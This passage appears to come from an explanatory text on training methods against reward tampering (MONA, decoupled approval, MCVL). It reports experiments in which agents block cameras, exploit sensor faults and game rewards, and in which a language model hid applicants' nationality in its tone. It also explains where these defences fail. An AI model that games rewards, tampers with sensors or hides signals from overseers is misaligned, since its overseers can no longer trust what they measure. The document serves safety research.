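where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long tasks, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

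Suppose the cellar's agent has 100 hours left and three options. Honest pumping earns 0.8 points an hour. Cleaning the pump's filter takes an hour and raises later earnings to 0.85 points an hour. Tampering takes ten hours, during which the agent earns nothing, and raises later earnings to one point an hour. The overseer understands that a clean filter will gain about 5 points and sees no use in the first step of the tampering.

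| Next step | Total over 100 hours | Reward this hour | Approval | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump honestly | 80 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Clean the filter | 84 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Start tampering | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training favors tampering, while MONA favors cleaning the filter. MONA does so even if the overseer does not recognize the tampering, as long as the overseer has no reason to think that step is useful.

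Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is. MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that raises the reward within one step, such as switching off the cellar lamp.

#### The Camera Dropbox experiments

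Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on sensor tampering in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box enter the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can get both into the hole. It would earn 0.94 points if it pushed in one box in 6 steps without tampering, and 1.80 points if it blocked the camera and pushed in both in 20 steps.

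When the overseer had perfect foresight, agents that optimized one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. Shortsighted agents now failed more often, but even with large errors, the agent did well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked these results and tried replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one.

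| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast but do not come from a new training run. For the third row, Heath trained two simple classifiers on 512 sampled situations, one to predict the intended behavior and one to predict hacking. The approval was the difference between their outputs.

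Learned approval therefore reduced intended behavior by 88 percentage points in this comparison, but this is weak evidence about how much of the gap would last. The learned-approval agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's configurations had only one run. An agent that rarely completes anything also has little opportunity to cheat, so it may have avoided hacking only because it had learned very little. The classifiers also depended on knowledge of which behavior counted as hacking, and MONA is attractive mainly because the overseer doesn't need that knowledge.

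#### When approval depends on results

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows why the overseer should not use outcomes. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, and MONA prevented this. In one example, the ordinarily trained model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

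The researchers then based the approval for each rewritten application on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The hidden signal came back because a tone that led the frozen model to the rewarded decision also earned approval.

This result conflicts with Silver and Sutton's advice. Measured outcomes reward any route to a good measurement, including routes nobody understands, while an overseer's predictions reward only routes that seem sensible in advance. Farquhar and colleagues consider predictions safer for future systems with superhuman abilities, and suggest dealing with one-step deception in other ways. For a designer today, the choice depends on whether the measurement or the overseer is easier to fool. A laboratory measurement of a material's strength may be harder to fake than a rater's opinion of the recipe, but a step count is easier to fake if the agent can raise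 it with a paint shaker.

Relying on predictions means giving up good strategies that no overseer would foresee. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in a game against Lee Sedol, top players thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. MONA would have been unlikely to teach such a move. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

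### Rate an action that the agent did not take

Tampering that works in a single step can still pay if it raises the agent's own rating. One defense is to have a person rate each action before the agent carries it out, so that the action cannot affect its rating. But the agent would then have to wait for a person at every step. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, found a way to get similar protection without the wait:

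1. In the current situation, the policy chooses two actions at random, independently of each other.
2. The agent carries out one of them.
3. The rater scores the other, which is called the query.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to its score.

Suppose the cellar's agent chooses with equal probability between pumping, which the rater scores 0.8, and breaking into the rating program, which the rater scores 0.1. If the agent breaks in, the program adds 5 points to every score it records in that hour. In ordinary training, pumping gets 0.8 and breaking in gets 5.1. With decoupled approval, the extra points are equally likely to go to either query:

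| Query | Score if the agent pumps | Score if it breaks in | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping | 0.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Breaking in | 0.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 |

The averages differ by 0.7, exactly as they would without tampering, so training still favors pumping.

The general proof is short. Write *k* for the query, *δ*(*k*) for its true approval, and *c* for the amount that tampering adds. A policy-gradient method changes the policy in proportion to the average of

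(*δ*(*k*) + *c*) · ∇log *π*(*k*),

where the last factor is the direction that makes *k* more likely. Because *c* depends on the action taken and not on the query, its contribution is the average of *c* multiplied by the average of ∇log *π*(*k*). The second average is always zero, since the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one and making some more likely makes others less likely. Only the true approval affects the average update, though the varying extra points do make individual updates noisier.

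The proof holds only if tampering shifts all scores by the same amount. Suppose breaking in adds 5 points only to scores for breaking in. Pumping then averages 0.8 and breaking in averages 2.6, so training favors tampering again. An agent would cause this if it persuaded its rater that tampering is a good idea. If an agent instead replaced every score with the same number, there would be nothing to learn from the scores.

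Decoupled approval also relies on the rater to foresee consequences, since training accounts only for the current action. Everitt and colleagues' earlier proposal for decoupled feedback gives feedback on a randomly chosen state, whereas decoupled approval gives it only on the agent's current situation. That makes the feedback more relevant to what the agent is doing, but any misunderstanding of the situation affects both possible actions.

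Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed the task well. The approval came from a program that always gave accurate scores, so the experiments did not test how well the method works when people make mistakes in their approval.

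### Screen what the agent learns from

Stumbling on a way to tamper need not change an agent's behavior if training ignores the discovery. Opryshko and colleagues developed *modification-considering value learning* (MCVL) to filter out such experiences. It applies to agents that store their past steps and train on samples of them. Each step consists of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation.

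1. Before the main training, the designer collects experience that contains no tampering. The agent uses it to train a reward model and a value function, which estimates future reward.
2. After each new step, the agent compares the reward it received with the reward model's prediction. If they nearly match, it stores the step.
3. If they differ, the agent makes two copies of itself. It trains one with the new step included and the other without it, for equally long.
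4. It scores both copies' behavior with the present reward model and value function.
5. It stores the new step only if including it does not lower the score. Otherwise it discards the step and restarts the episode.

Suppose the cellar's agent pins the float, switches off the lamp and receives 1 point, although its reward model predicted 0.1. The copy that learns from this hour tampers all the time, and the present reward model gives it 10 points over 100 hours. The copy that doesn't learn from it pumps without tampering and gets 80, so the agent discards that hour's experience. If the agent instead discovers a better pump speed, the copy that learns from it might get 85, and the agent keeps that experience. This is a practical version of the idea that an agent should judge changes to its goals by its present goals, which was studied in theory by Hibbard and by Everitt and colleagues.

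The copies need enough training for the new experience to change their behavior. When the researchers compared policies before and after a single training update, the check was unreliable. By the time the policy began to change, the value function had already learned to favor the hack.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the scores of both copies are within *ε* of their true returns, the agent never accepts a step that would lower the true return by more than 2*ε*, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2*ε*. The bound is 2*ε* because one score may be too high while the other is too low. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so many small losses could still add up.

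#### Results with simulated sensor faults

The researchers tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots. Two of the robots had simplified versions of the sensor faults described earlier. One fault imitated a saturated accelerometer by giving a four-legged robot a bonus of ten times its contact force whenever both the force and the robot's speed passed certain thresholds. The other imitated an optical-flow sensor too close to the ground by giving a running robot 1 point for every millimeter its front dipped below a reference height, once it was low and fast enough. The third robot, an arm, could earn 50 points by staying in a small region for 15 steps instead of reaching for its target.

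In all seven tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the standard learning algorithms exploited the false one. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

Much of the benefit came from the safe starting data. The researchers trained other agents on a frozen reward model fitted to that data, without screening any experience. In five of the seven tasks, these agents matched agents trained on the true reward. The clearest evidence that screening helps comes from a gridworld where the supervisor is sometimes absent. Agents with the frozen model learned to cheat there, but MCVL agents did not.

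Without any starting data, MCVL did no better than the standard algorithm. For the robots, data from random movements was enough, because random movements rarely trigger the faults. In the gridworlds, agents found the hacks so quickly that the researchers had to collect the starting data in versions where the hack was impossible. An owner could do something similar by limiting the pump's speed and leaving the lamp on for the first month. If the starting data contain a bad reward, the method will preserve it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat race, where a reward model that had learned to reward hitting the targets would also reward circling to hit them. The check in step 2 also misses any tampering that raises the reward by less than the chosen threshold.

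In the tomato garden with the bucket, MCVL worked only when the researchers scored the two copies with a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. If they had used only the agent's observations, the copy that wore the bucket would have seemed to have a perfectly watered garden. For this kind of tampering, MCVL therefore needs an accurate world model, as a belief-based reward does.
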